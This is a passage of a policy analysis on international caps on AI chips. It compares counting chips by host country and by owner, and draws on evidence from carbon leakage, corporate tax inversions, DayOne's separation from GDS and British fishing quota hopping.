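Leakage appears most clearly in new investment. In *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage*, Koch and Basse Mama (2019) found that the average effect on German multinationals' foreign investment was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. But firms that could move easily ("footloose" firms) invested 52% more outside the EU than they otherwise would have (give or take 47 points). These firms emitted little, so few emissions moved with them. Regulated firms as a whole also had 28% more affiliates outside the EU (give or take 24 points), possibly in preparation for later moves.

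For AI chips, new investment matters more than existing operations because, at the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, chips now in use would be less than a tenth of the world's stock in two years, even if none wore out. A cap would slow that growth, but most of the chips it affected would still be ones that firms had not yet installed. AI developers can also send their product over a network, which makes it easier for them to move. The $11,000 is more than a quarter of the price of a GB200 chip, so it is a much stronger reason to move than a carbon price of €10 was for most manufacturers.

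Electricity may be a better comparison than steel, because power companies, like data centers, can supply customers across a border without shipping anything. California and a group of northeastern states cap emissions from power plants, and one modeling study put leakage from California's system at 45%. In the observed data, coal-fired generation outside the regulated states rose by a small but statistically significant amount. Other generation rose more on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. According to Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, regulated firms in China's regional carbon trading pilots shifted emissions to sister companies in other regions, even though the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. How easily firms can move their operations may therefore matter more than the carbon price.

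A chip cap also leaves firms fewer ways to comply at home than a carbon cap does. The firms that De Jonghe and colleagues studied could switch fuels or make their plants more efficient and still sell as much as before. A more efficient chip saves electricity, but all its computing power still counts toward the cap. Better software can get more work out of each unit of computing power. Beyond that, a firm has to cancel its plans, buy another firm's place under the cap or go abroad. If outside countries could buy chips freely, leakage would probably be higher than researchers have observed under the EU ETS.

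### Why a border charge would miss computing

The EU now tries to reduce leakage with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Under the rules described in ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, companies that import at least 50 tonnes of covered goods a year must declare the emissions from producing them and hand in a matching number of certificates. The obligation began on 1 January 2026, but certificates go on sale only in February 2027, and the first deadline for handing them in is 30 September 2027.

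The certificate price follows the EU's allowance price. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* lists it as €75.36 per tonne of emissions for the first quarter of 2026. Before deductions, an importer would owe about €151 for a tonne of steel whose production emitted two tonnes. One deduction reflects the free allowances that EU producers still receive, which the EU is phasing out as it phases in the charge. Another covers carbon prices already paid abroad. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that Turkey's trading system explicitly qualifies. This second deduction gives outside governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. An agreement on chips would benefit from a similar incentive.

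Even for physical goods, the charge has gaps. The Brussels think tank Bruegel points out that it does not help European companies in export markets. Importers can also avoid it by bringing in lightly processed steel or aluminium products instead of the metal. In December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from 2028 (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). They have yet to adopt the change formally.

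All of this depends on a customs border. Since April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *EU CBAM*, only authorized importers may bring covered goods into the EU. Computing done in N reaches A as data, which passes no customs post. Electricity isn't trucked in either, but it flows through a limited number of metered lines. The amount of data is almost no guide to the amount of computing behind it, since a model that took 100,000 chips several months to train fits on a few drives.

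Members could instead ban imports of AI services developed in outside countries, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests. That might stop an N company from openly selling a chatbot to customers in A. The ban would be harder to apply to a company from A that trains its model in N and runs it in A, because regulators would need to know where the training took place. A could require its own companies to report where they train their models, but it would then be regulating them as owners or users, which the host rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

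### Refusing to supply outside countries

Chips pass through customs, even if computing may not. Almost any country can burn coal, but a data center in N depends on a narrow supply chain for AI chips. It needs processors from TSMC and memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If the countries where these companies operate were members of the agreement, they could block exports of advanced chips to countries outside it.

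*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a refusal under the name "Secure Chips Agreement". The agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material. A country could buy large quantities of the most advanced chips only after committing to safe practices and passing checks by an international agency.

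A refusal would make leakage negative in the example. Suppose the chips in N last five years and are evenly spread in age. N then loses 7 units a year and falls from 35 to 14 in three years. If it would have kept 35 without the agreement, and the cap still keeps 30 units out of the member countries, leakage is (14 − 35) ÷ 30, or −70%. The agreement would then reduce the number of chips both inside and outside the member countries. The refusal would also remove most of the reward for staying out, since N couldn't get the chips to fill new data centers.

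But firms in A could no longer avoid the cap by moving to N. The cost of moving would no longer limit the quota price, which could rise far above $11,000 per chip. Smuggling, which already gets around US export controls, would then become more profitable. The refusal would also have to cover a company's shipments to its own foreign data centers. Otherwise, A's firms could buy chips at home and send them to N without selling them to anyone.

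China's membership matters most. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined the agreement, it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to make state-of-the-art chips. If China stayed out, it could supply other outside countries with its own, weaker chips. The leverage may also fade. Richardson and colleagues warn that countries may respond to US export controls by adopting substitute technologies or reorganizing their supply chains, and a broader refusal to supply chips would give them more reason to do so.

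### A draft treaty that works through the host

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines supervision by host governments with a refusal to supply chips to countries outside the agreement. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and place nearly all AI chips under the supervision of a new international agency, but it sets no national caps on chips.

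Article V requires each party to ensure that every "covered chip cluster" within its jurisdiction is in a facility it has declared to the agency. A cluster is covered if its chips are in one place or networked together and total more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They must also give the agency a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. If countries later agreed on a cap that counted chips by host country, they could get most of each country's count by adding up the chips in its register.

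Ownership matters little in this system. The If Anyone Builds It commentary on Article V says that large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, which the commentary describes as no great burden because cloud customers already work this way. The draft accepts that chips may be far from their users and relies on monitoring what the chips do.

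The word "jurisdiction" is ambiguous because it can rest on either territory or nationality. Most duties in the draft make sense mainly for the host country, such as the duty to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. In the example, firms from A and C own 30 of the 35 units in N, which is not a party to the agreement. If jurisdiction means territory, nobody has to declare those chips. If it includes companies abroad, A and C are responsible for them, but the agency would still need N's permission to inspect them.

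The draft's terms are severe for countries that don't join. Under Article I, only parties have the right to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Article VI sets a presumption that any sale or transfer of chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party will be refused. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence may take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on the hardware. The parties promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but a non-party has not promised this and might well retaliate.

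The draft also tries to stop countries from joining, collecting chips and then leaving. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand over its covered clusters to the agency's control or make them permanently unusable. The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, even between parties. The If Anyone Builds It commentary on Article VI explains that this is because chips last only a few years, while a factory could keep producing them long after a country had left.

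Non-parties could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, under the agency's supervision, although the commentary suggests that parties could ban this too. If the treaty also capped each member's chips and counted them by host country, the rented chips would count toward the host's cap. A host close to its cap would then have to choose between supplying its own firms and supplying customers from countries that had refused to join.

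## Counting by owner: building at home, or changing the owner on paper

Under the owner rule, a firm gains no room under the cap by building abroad. In the four-country example, A's count would be 120 whether its firms' units were all in A or all in N. The quota price is the same at every site, so it doesn't affect which site the firms choose.

If chips are counted by owner, a firm would compare sites as it would without a cap, by how soon they can open, how much they cost to build and run, and how safe they are. An American firm will often choose the United States, which ranks second of ten countries in the Carnegie model, and first once the model allows for even a short war in the Gulf.

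### How strong is the pull toward home?

The owner rule should therefore keep more data centers at home than the host rule would, but its effect compared with no cap is less obvious. A rough estimate from Richardson and colleagues' data suggests that American firms own about 89% of the world's AI compute and the United States hosts about 75%. If so, around one in six American-owned chips is abroad. The owners put them there without a cap pushing them to, and their reasons for doing so would remain under the owner rule.

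A binding cap makes losing access to a data center abroad a more serious risk. A firm can normally buy or rent other chips, but once its country has reached the cap, it may be unable to buy any, because the lost chips still count. C's firms own 60 units at home and 20 in N, which puts C at its cap of 80. If N's government cut the power to those 20 units, C's firms could use only 60, but C's count would stay at 80, so they could not add 20 more elsewhere. If N instead seized the 20 units and became their legal owner, C's count would fall to 60. Its firms would then have room under the cap to replace the chips, but would still bear the financial loss. C would have to decide whether to dispute N's ownership or accept it to keep its count lower.

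The owner rule gives A's government a further reason to want the chips back. A data center that A's firms own in N uses up part of A's allowance, which it would not do under the host rule, while the local benefits still go to N. If A's government allocates places under the cap, it could reserve some for sites at home or sell those more cheaply. The pressure to build at home may therefore come more from governments than from firms.

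Host governments would have the opposite incentive. Under the host rule, A's firms use 20 of the 40 units in B's allowance. Under the owner rule, those 20 count toward A's allowance, and B can host as many foreign chips as its grid can power without using any of its own. A country that had been rationing sites for foreign firms would have a reason to start competing for those firms.

### Power, customers and local demands

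Companies can get a data center sooner in some countries. DayOne, a Singapore-based company, builds data centers and rents them to cloud and internet companies. It combines Singapore's network connections with cheaper land and power in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and room to expand on the Indonesian island of Batam. According to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a Chinese news report on DayOne's share prospectus, prefabricated modules have cut the company's delivery time to between 8.5 and 12 months. The American average in the Carnegie model is 24 months. The two figures may not be measured from the same starting point, and a company selling shares has an incentive to quote its best times. Still, if a foreign site did open a year sooner, that could outweigh most of the other differences in the model.

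Customers and regulators can also limit where a data center can be built. TikTok, the video platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, has announced two data centers in the Finnish towns of Kouvola and Lahti since 2025, for a total of €2 billion. 金融界's *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026) describes them as part of TikTok's response to the EU's strict data rules. DayOne's prospectus mentions a fully booked 281-megawatt project in the same two towns. If ByteDance owns the machines there, an owner rule would count them as China's, but moving them to China would defeat the purpose of the Finnish sites.

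Many governments also want computing in their own countries. Nvidia calls the projects they support "sovereign AI", and Epoch AI estimates that these made up around 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025. Companies rather than states seem to own most of the chips in these projects. A foreign cloud company that wants these governments as customers may have to build locally however chips are counted.

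### A sale that moves nothing

The owner rule has a weakness that the host rule doesn't share, which is that a country can meet its cap by selling chips and continuing to use them where they are. A, which is 20 units over its cap, could comply if its firms sold 20 of the units located there to a company from N and rented them back the same day.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
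| Owned by A's firms (cap: 100) | 120 | 100 |
| Owned by N's firms (no cap) | 5 | 25 |
| Standing in A | 90 | 90 |
| Used by A's firms | 120 | 120 |

A now complies, but the machines, their location, the engineers who use them and the programs they run are unchanged, and the world still has 215 units. Measured by ownership, leakage is 100%, because every unit that left A's count went to an owner that no cap applies to. A's firms can also keep growing by renting new chips that the company from N buys and installs in A, since those chips don't enter A's count.

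This kind of deal, a sale and leaseback, costs money because the new owner has to finance the chips and will want a profit. A GB200 with its share of the server costs about $45,000, and its value averages about half of that over a four-year life. If the new owner's financing costs and profit together add three percentage points a year to what A's firms would pay for capital, the extra cost is roughly $22,500 × 0.03 × 4, or $2,700 per chip. Over twelve years and three generations of chips, the total would be about $6,500 at the Carnegie model's discount rate.

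Under the host rule, the comparable cost is the $11,000 that a year's delay abroad would add. A sale and leaseback is cheaper than that delay if the outside owner adds less than about five percentage points a year. The outside owner's premium would also limit the quota price under the owner rule, as the cost of moving does under the host rule. The three-point premium is an assumption, though, and an outside owner with few competitors could charge more.

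Renting is workable at the largest scale, since OpenAI and Anthropic already do it. Before its merger with SpaceX, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, but it now rents compute to others too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Developers that already rent would not need a sale and leaseback, because they could sign their next contract with an owner from an outside country.

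Members could forbid the sale, but an ordinary export ban would not cover it because the chips never cross a border. The ban would have to cover transfers of ownership inside member countries, as the draft treaty on superintelligence in effect does. A's firms would then have to look for a buyer inside the agreement, such as one in A's ally B, which has 30 units of spare allowance under the owner rule.

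### What counts as the owner

How easily a firm can change the owner on paper depends on how the agreement defines the owner's nationality. There are at least five candidates:

- **Place of incorporation:** the country under whose law the company exists. It is a matter of public record, but a company can acquire a new one by filing documents.
- **Headquarters:** the country where the company has its head office.
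- **Ultimate parent:** the country where the company at the top of the corporate group has its headquarters.
- **Majority stake:** the country whose residents and companies hold more than half of the shares.
- **Effective control:** the country of whoever actually makes the decisions, whatever the share register says.

International law has often determined a company's nationality by where it is incorporated rather than by who owns it. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of a company with mostly Belgian shareholders, because the company was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada. But the court was deciding which state could bring a claim, so it did not have to consider whether the company would change nationality to escape a limit.

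The table shows whether a chip owned by a firm from A would still count to A after five changes on paper.

| Change | Incorporation | Headquarters | Ultimate parent | Majority stake | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to an independent company in N, then leaseback | No | No | No | No | Only if a long lease counts as control |
| Transfer to a fully owned subsidiary in N | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
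| Transfer to a joint venture in N, with the firm keeping 40% | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the firm makes the decisions |
| New legal home in N, head office stays in A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if most shareholders are from A | Yes |
| Head office moves to N, legal home stays in A | Yes | No | No | Yes, if most shareholders are from A | Depends on who decides |

The subsidiary is the easiest to deal with. A firm in A could set up a special purpose vehicle in N solely to hold chips, and a rule that looks only at the direct owner would count those chips toward N. The owner rule as defined here includes an ultimate-parent test, which traces the shares up to the firm in A and counts the chips toward A.

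Joint ventures are harder because the firm really does give up part of the ownership. Suppose a firm from A owns 40% of a venture with 10 units, and an investor from N owns 60%. The majority test counts none of the units toward A. A control test counts all 10 toward A if the contract lets the firm from A decide what the chips do. A third option is to divide the units in proportion to the shares, with 4 counted toward A and 6 toward N. Firms then have no reason to stop just short of 50%, because the count doesn't jump there. But the firm could still reduce A's count to 1 by cutting its share to 10% and lending the venture the rest of the money, since a loan isn't a share.

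Majority tests also need a rule for adding shares together. If two firms from A each hold 40% of a venture and an investor from N holds 20%, no single owner has a majority, but A's firms together hold 80%. For a publicly traded company, the test may give no stable result, because shares change hands every day and are often held by funds for investors in many countries.

None of the tests of corporate nationality catches a genuine sale and leaseback, because the new owner really is a company from N. The agreement would need a test based on the terms of the lease instead. Accounting rules already include such tests, because companies have long used leases to keep assets and debts off their books. Under US rules, a sale and leaseback is not a sale if the lease amounts to a purchase, for example because it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean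 at least 75%. If the seller leased back new chips for three years and they lasted four, it would still have to list them as its own. A two-year lease might pass, unless the seller was reasonably certain to renew it or the rent covered nearly the whole value of the chips.

An agreement could adopt such a test, but it would cover much more than disguised sales. A developer that rents a whole data center for most of the chips' life would count as their owner under the cap, instead of the cloud company. A contract for a set amount of computing that lets the provider choose the machines would usually still count as a service, so developers close to the cap would presumably ask for such contracts.

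### Companies that changed nationality to save tax

No firm has yet sold chips to get under a cap, but many American companies have changed their legal nationality to pay less tax. Until 2018 the United States taxed its companies on their worldwide profits at rates of up to 35%, although tax on most foreign profits was due only when they brought the money home. In a corporate inversion, a US company became the subsidiary of a foreign parent, usually in a country with lower taxes, and its shareholders swapped their shares for shares in the parent. Factories, staff and managers mostly stayed where they were.

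The first well-known case was the engineering firm McDermott, which adopted a Panamanian parent in the early 1980s. Between the late 1990s and 2002, a larger group of companies, including Tyco and Ingersoll-Rand, moved their legal homes to Bermuda. Many of the new parent companies were little more than a registered address.

Congress responded in 2004 with a law that taxes the foreign parent as an American company if the US company's former shareholders own at least 80% of it. If they own at least 60% but less than 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but the group loses some tax benefits for ten years. Below 60%, the law has no effect. It also exempts groups with substantial business in the parent's country, which since 2012 has meant having at least a quarter of their employees, assets and income there.

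The law largely ended moves to empty shells, but companies began inverting by merging with real foreign businesses large enough to bring their old shareholders' stake below 80%, or ideally below 60%. The Congressional Research Service counted 47 inversions in the decade to 2014, more than in the previous twenty years. The Congressional Budget Office found that inverting companies' total tax as a share of their earnings fell by more than a third on average.

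The Treasury then tightened the rules three times, in September 2014, November 2015 and April 2016. The 2014 rules made it harder to use untaxed foreign profits after an inversion, or to adjust the size of either company beforehand to get under a threshold. Within weeks, the drug company AbbVie gave up its $54 billion purchase of Shire. The medical device maker Medtronic still bought Covidien, but paid for it differently. Medtronic's legal home is now Ireland, though it still runs its business from Minnesota.

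The rules of April 2016 dealt with foreign companies that had grown by buying American ones. Pfizer was about to merge with one such company, Ireland's Allergan, in a deal worth $160 billion. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the merged company, below the 60% threshold. The new rules excluded from this calculation any shares that the foreign partner had issued to buy US companies in the previous three years. If, say, 20 of Allergan's 44 percentage points had come from such purchases, Pfizer's stake for tax purposes would have been 56 ÷ (56 + 24), or 70%. The companies canceled the merger two days after the Treasury published the rules.

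Large inversions became rare after that. But Congress cut the corporate tax rate to 21% at the end of 2017, which removed much of the gain from inverting, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the rules would have achieved alone. The timing of the two cancellations is better evidence that firms respond when a rule blocks a specific route, and the 2004 law is evidence that they also look for another route.

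For the largest chip owners, a full inversion would be difficult. If an agreement adopted the 2004 thresholds, a company worth $3 trillion would need a foreign partner worth more than $750 billion to get below 80%, and more than $2 trillion to get below 60%. Few companies outside the United States are that large. But the 2004 law applies only when a foreign company takes over substantially all of a US company's property, and a firm near a chip cap could sell only its chips and keep its brand, staff and software. To prevent this, a law modeled on the inversion rules would have to apply to each sale of chips as well as to changes in the company itself.

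### How DayOne stopped being a Chinese subsidiary

DayOne shows how quickly ownership can change in the AI industry without a change of headquarters. It began in 2022 as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data center operator headquartered in Shanghai, and was then called DigitalLand Holdings, or GDS International. Like GDS, it was a Cayman Islands company, but its headquarters was in Singapore from the start.

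| Date | GDS's share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100% | GDS sets up the company |
| March 2024 | 56.1% (expected) | First outside investors agree to put in $587 million |
| December 2024 | 35.6% | Second funding round closes |
| January 2026 | about 24% (estimated) | DayOne agrees to buy back $385 million of shares from GDS |
| Late April 2026 | about 19.9% | Third funding round has grown |
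| October 2026 | 19.4% | DayOne files for a US stock market listing |

The second round was the decisive step. In October 2024, GDS (2024) announced that mostly new American investors, led by the investment firm Coatue, would put in $1 billion. GDS chose not to buy any of the new shares, and it would no longer include the company in its consolidated accounts or have the right to appoint a majority of the board. The round closed on December 31, according to GDS, and the next day the company became DayOne (2025), which introduced itself as an independent group. The buyback followed in January 2026, according to *Data Centre Operator DayOne Buying Back $385M in Shares From GDS* (Caillavet, 2026). By the time DayOne (2026) announced its listing plans in October, Coatue and the investment firm Hillhouse each held about 19.5%, slightly more than GDS.

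The companies said the reason was financial. In GDS's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2024), its chairman, William Huang, described the first round as a step toward financing the international business separately. By then, GDS had put about $595 million into that business. DayOne did need capital. It has raised about $6.4 billion from shareholders since 2022, had $4.9 billion of debt in June 2026, and says in its prospectus that its operations bring in far less cash than it needs.

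Some commentators also see a political motive in the separation. 金融界's article connects it to US-China tension and to regulatory pressure on TikTok. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* (2026) calls it a "Singapore flip", a term for a Chinese business becoming Singaporean to gain access to Western investors and buyers. Its other example is the AI startup Manus, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and closed its Chinese offices before Meta agreed to buy it. Neither article quotes anyone at GDS or DayOne giving a political motive. The separation could have had both a financial and a political purpose, but only the financial one is on record.

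DayOne's nationality now depends on which of the five definitions is used. It has always been a Cayman company by incorporation and a Singaporean one by headquarters. By ultimate parent or majority stake, it was Chinese until the last day of 2024. It has had no majority owner since then, so under an ultimate-parent test it would probably count as its own parent, and therefore as Singaporean. Effective control is debatable, because GDS can't appoint most of the board but Huang still chairs both companies. Asia Tech Review suggests that he may have to step back to satisfy regulators and investors.

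One customer, which The Information has identified as ByteDance, provided almost 70% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) still classes DayOne as linked to China, mainly because of ByteDance. That classification depends on who uses the buildings, which a rule based on shareholders would not consider.

DayOne's nationality may hardly matter for a chip cap, however, because the company rents out space, power and cooling to customers who install and run their own servers. Garcia Herrero estimates that 84% of data centers in Southeast Asia are shared or rented facilities of this type, while 48% of live American capacity is in data centers that companies built for themselves. An owner rule would assign the chips to whoever owns the servers, so the sale of DayOne's shares would not have changed the count.

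Finding that owner can be difficult. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one DayOne site in Johor holds the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, about a third of what OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. It lists the chips' owner as unknown. The chips would count toward China if ByteDance owns them, and toward the United States if an American cloud company does. If the tenant leases its servers from a third company, they would count toward that company's country. Epoch AI could estimate the site's computing power from satellite images and cooling equipment, but the owner's name would have to come from contracts.

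## Spreading chips among allied countries

A's firms can also get around their country's cap with help from its ally B. Under the owner rule, B's companies can buy chips from A's firms, and under the host rule, B can offer A's firms sites for data centers. In both cases, A's firms can use more computing power than A's cap allows without either country breaking the agreement.

### Using an ally's allowance under each rule

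Under the host rule, B hosts 30 units and has a cap of 40. A's firms can add 10 units at home, which fills A's cap, and then 10 more in B, which fills B's. Any further units have to be built in N or not at all.

Under the owner rule, A starts 20 units over its cap, and B has used only 10 of its 40. A's firms own 20 units in B. If they sell these to companies from B and rent them back, A's count falls to 100 and B's rises to 30, without any chips moving. Companies from B could then buy another 10 units before B reaches its cap, and rent those to A's firms as well.

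| | A's count (cap: 100) | B's count (cap: 40) | All members (caps: 220) | Used by A's firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host rule, at the start | 90 | 30 | 180 | 120 |
| After A's firms build 10 in A and 10 in B | 100 | 40 | 200 | 140 |
| Owner rule, at the start | 120 | 10 | 210 | 120 |
| After the sale of 20 units in B | 100 | 30 | 210 | 120 |
| After B's companies buy 10 more and rent them out | 100 | 40 | 220 | 130 |

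The last column includes the 10 units in N, which count toward no country's cap under the host rule. Excluding uncounted units, A's firms end up with 130 units under either rule, which is the two caps combined (140) minus the 10 units that B's firms use. In effect, the alliance's combined cap has replaced A's cap as the limit on A's firms.

Under the host rule, the extra 10 units have to be in B, so someone has to build a data center there. The owner rule allows them to be anywhere, including in A, because only the buyer's nationality matters. Allies could therefore pool their whole allowance without changing where they plan to build data centers.

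Which ally has room also matters more under the host rule. Moving a new site to Finland or Canada would cost an American firm at most $11,000 per chip, based on break-even prices from the Carnegie siting model, while moving it to Germany would cost at least $17,500. Under the owner rule, a sale and leaseback would cost the same wherever the chips are, at an assumed $6,500 or so per chip.

B's government could charge A's firms for places under its cap. If the quota price in A were $15,000 per chip and a site in B were worth $11,000 less per chip than one in A, the firms would pay B up to $4,000 for each place. They would pay less if N offered a cheaper way to avoid A's quota price. If members refused to supply chips to N, firms could expand only in allied countries, and unused places under those countries' caps would become more valuable.

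### Whether the agreement still works

Under the host rule, chips that firms move to N drop out of the count, while chips they place in B are still counted. The members' total can't exceed 220, however A and B divide their share. Pooling does no harm if the agreement is only meant to slow AI development worldwide and the negotiators expected every country to fill its cap.

It does more harm if the caps contain slack. Suppose B's firms would never own more than 15 units. Under the owner rule, with A and C at their caps, the members' total would level off at 195 units. If A's firms use the other 25 units of B's allowance, the total rises to 220. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had this problem. It let Russia and Ukraine emit as much as they had in 1990, although their emissions had since fallen steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry. Both could sell the difference, which critics called "hot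 air", to countries that would otherwise have had to cut their emissions.

If the agreement is also meant to keep any one country from getting far ahead, it matters who controls the chips in B. A's firms could serve their customers from B and use the chips this frees at home for training, so A could train larger models even without using the chips in B for training. But the firms would have less control over the chips in B than over those at home. B's government could cut the power, and under the owner rule B's companies could refuse to renew the leases. That would matter in a dispute between A and B, but probably not in one between A and C if B sided with A.

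C's reaction depends on whether it saw A and B as one bloc when it agreed to the caps. If it did, it accepted a ratio of 140 units to 80, and pooling doesn't change that ratio. If it saw B as a separate country with its own plans, it accepted 100 to 80 against A, and firms from A now have 130. C could respond by looking for its own partner with spare allowance. In the next round of negotiations, this demand would give small countries a reason to ask for much higher caps than they need.

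### The case for a compute coalition

One can also see pooling as a sensible division of labor among allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone and should spread it among democratic allies, though they don't discuss a cap on chips. They envision a loose, informal network of partners, meant to give democracies a lead over authoritarian states rather than to speed up AI construction overall.

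Part of the argument for spreading chips among allies is about electricity. In 2023, the United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours and China about 9,500. Together, the United States, Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India are well ahead of China. Allies also have sites that the United States lacks, such as those near Canada's hydroelectric dams, and they have capital to invest. Norway's Government Pension Fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. A network of data centers spread over several countries is harder to disable than one in a single place, and voters may object less if no country has to host everything.

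An ally that hosts the chips gets construction spending, some jobs and tax revenue. It can require foreign cloud companies to take local partners and share knowledge. Its armed forces can train their own models at home instead of relying on a foreign provider that might cut them off in a crisis. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that hosting doesn't give a government control of the models. The chips come from abroad, and a model running in a local data center soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

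Under a cap, A's firms could also crowd out B's own firms. This could be especially bad for B under the owner rule, because the chips that use up B's allowance might be in A. B's companies would earn a margin on the leases, but A would get the construction work and most of the taxes.

The coalition argument is a good reason to let allies share chips, but a weaker reason to count each ally's chips separately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add up the allies' electricity and compare the total with China's. A rival government that applied the same reasoning would want to add up the allies' chips too.

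### Quota hopping in British waters

No country has yet used another country's spare allowance under a chip cap. The closest documented case is in fishing, where Spanish companies used Britain's quota against the British government's wishes.

Since 1983 the European Community, now the EU, has divided the permitted catch of many fish stocks into national quotas. A catch counts toward the quota of the country whose flag the boat flies. Spain had a large fleet and limited rights in northern waters, so some Spanish owners registered boats in Britain through British companies, a practice known as quota hopping. The European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame Ltd* (1991) concerned 95 such boats. Owners had switched 53 of them from the Spanish register to the British one from 1980 onward. The other 42 had always been British, and the companies had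 bought most of them after 1983.

In chip terms, this was an owner rule that looked only at the place of incorporation. A majority-stake test would have counted most of the boats as Spain's. Quota hopping didn't in itself raise the total catch, because the boats still fished within Britain's quota. It harmed Britain by changing who benefited from the catch. In March 1996 Douglas Hogg, the Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, told Parliament that national quotas did not always benefit the fishing communities of the country that received them, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of debates. The Independent reported that European Commission officials conceded the practice made nonsense of national quotas.

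Britain tried to stop it with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which set up a new register and made the owners of every fishing boat reapply. A company could register a boat only if British citizens living in Britain, or companies that met the same conditions, held at least 75% of its shares. At least 75% of its directors also had to be British citizens living in Britain, and the boat had to be managed from Britain. All 95 boats failed at least one condition and stood to lose the right to fish from April 1989.

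The owners sued, and in July 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that the nationality and residence conditions broke Community law. Member states had promised to let each other's citizens set up businesses and buy shares on the same terms as their own, and national quotas did not excuse Britain from that promise. In March 1996 the court ruled that a state must pay for damage caused by a sufficiently serious breach, and in 1999 Britain's highest court confirmed that the owners could claim damages.

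The ruling depended on European law, so it wouldn't apply to an agreement between, say, the United States and Japan. But members of a chip agreement could repeat Britain's mistake. Britain added an ownership test on its own, years after the common system had begun and after foreign companies had bought their boats. If A and B want a test of ownership or control, they should put it in the agreement before anyone buys chips to get around the cap.

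### How much quota foreign owners hold

Foreign-owned boats took a small share of Britain's fish overall but a large share of a few species. An answer in Hansard put their 1996 share of the main quota species at 8% by weight, with 53% of plaice and 49% of hake but only 5% of cod and 1% of haddock. The estimate covered about 160 boats that officials believed to be wholly or partly foreign-owned. By March 1999 the number had fallen to about 140 (Hansard 1999).

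More recent figures measure the value of quota instead of the weight of the catch. *Brexit trade deal*, a BBC investigation by Barnes and Morris, found that foreign-owned companies held about a fifth of British quota by value in 2019. They held 55% in England and 85% in Wales, but only 4% in Scotland. The Welsh share is large partly because Wales has very little quota, most of it on one industrial trawler. *Poor Quota Management Decimating Coastal Livelihoods* (2025), by the British conservation charity Blue Marine Foundation, examines the 50 largest holdings on the official register of July 2023. It reports that Spanish residents held 78% of Welsh quota and that a single Dutch-owned vessel held 44% of England's.

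Because the measure changed, it is impossible to say how much foreign ownership has grown since 1996. But the differences within Britain suggest that the court ruling was only part of the cause, since Scotland was subject to the same European law as England. Many English fishermen sold their quota in the 1990s, when governments cut catches sharply, and foreign companies bought it as a long-term investment. The Scottish Fishermen's Federation told Barnes and Morris that Scotland's family businesses had held on through the bad years.

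Brexit didn't reverse the purchases either. An EU source told the BBC that British negotiators had at one point demanded that boats be majority British-owned to qualify for a larger catch, but the final deal contains no such rule. Emma Cardwell, a fisheries researcher, told Barnes and Morris that foreign companies would probably sue if the government took away quota they had bought in good faith. A country that tried to reclaim its chip allowance from foreign firms after some years could expect similar lawsuits.

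### What the economic link achieved

The European court did leave Britain one option, because it had already ruled that a country could require boats fishing its quota to have a real economic link with communities that depend on fishing. In 1999 Britain made such a link a license condition for larger boats, whoever owned them. A boat could comply by landing half its quota catch in Britain, hiring half its crew there or spending half its operating budget in British coastal areas. Owners could also agree on another arrangement with the authorities, usually giving some quota to small boats.

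The results were modest. *Economic Link* (2020), a consultation paper from Defra, the British environment department, reports that 99% of English boats landed at least half their quota catch in Britain. But the few exceptions were large. Between 2017 and 2019, English boats landed quota fish worth an average of £89 million a year in Britain and £80 million, nearly half the total, abroad. Thirteen boats landed fish only abroad.

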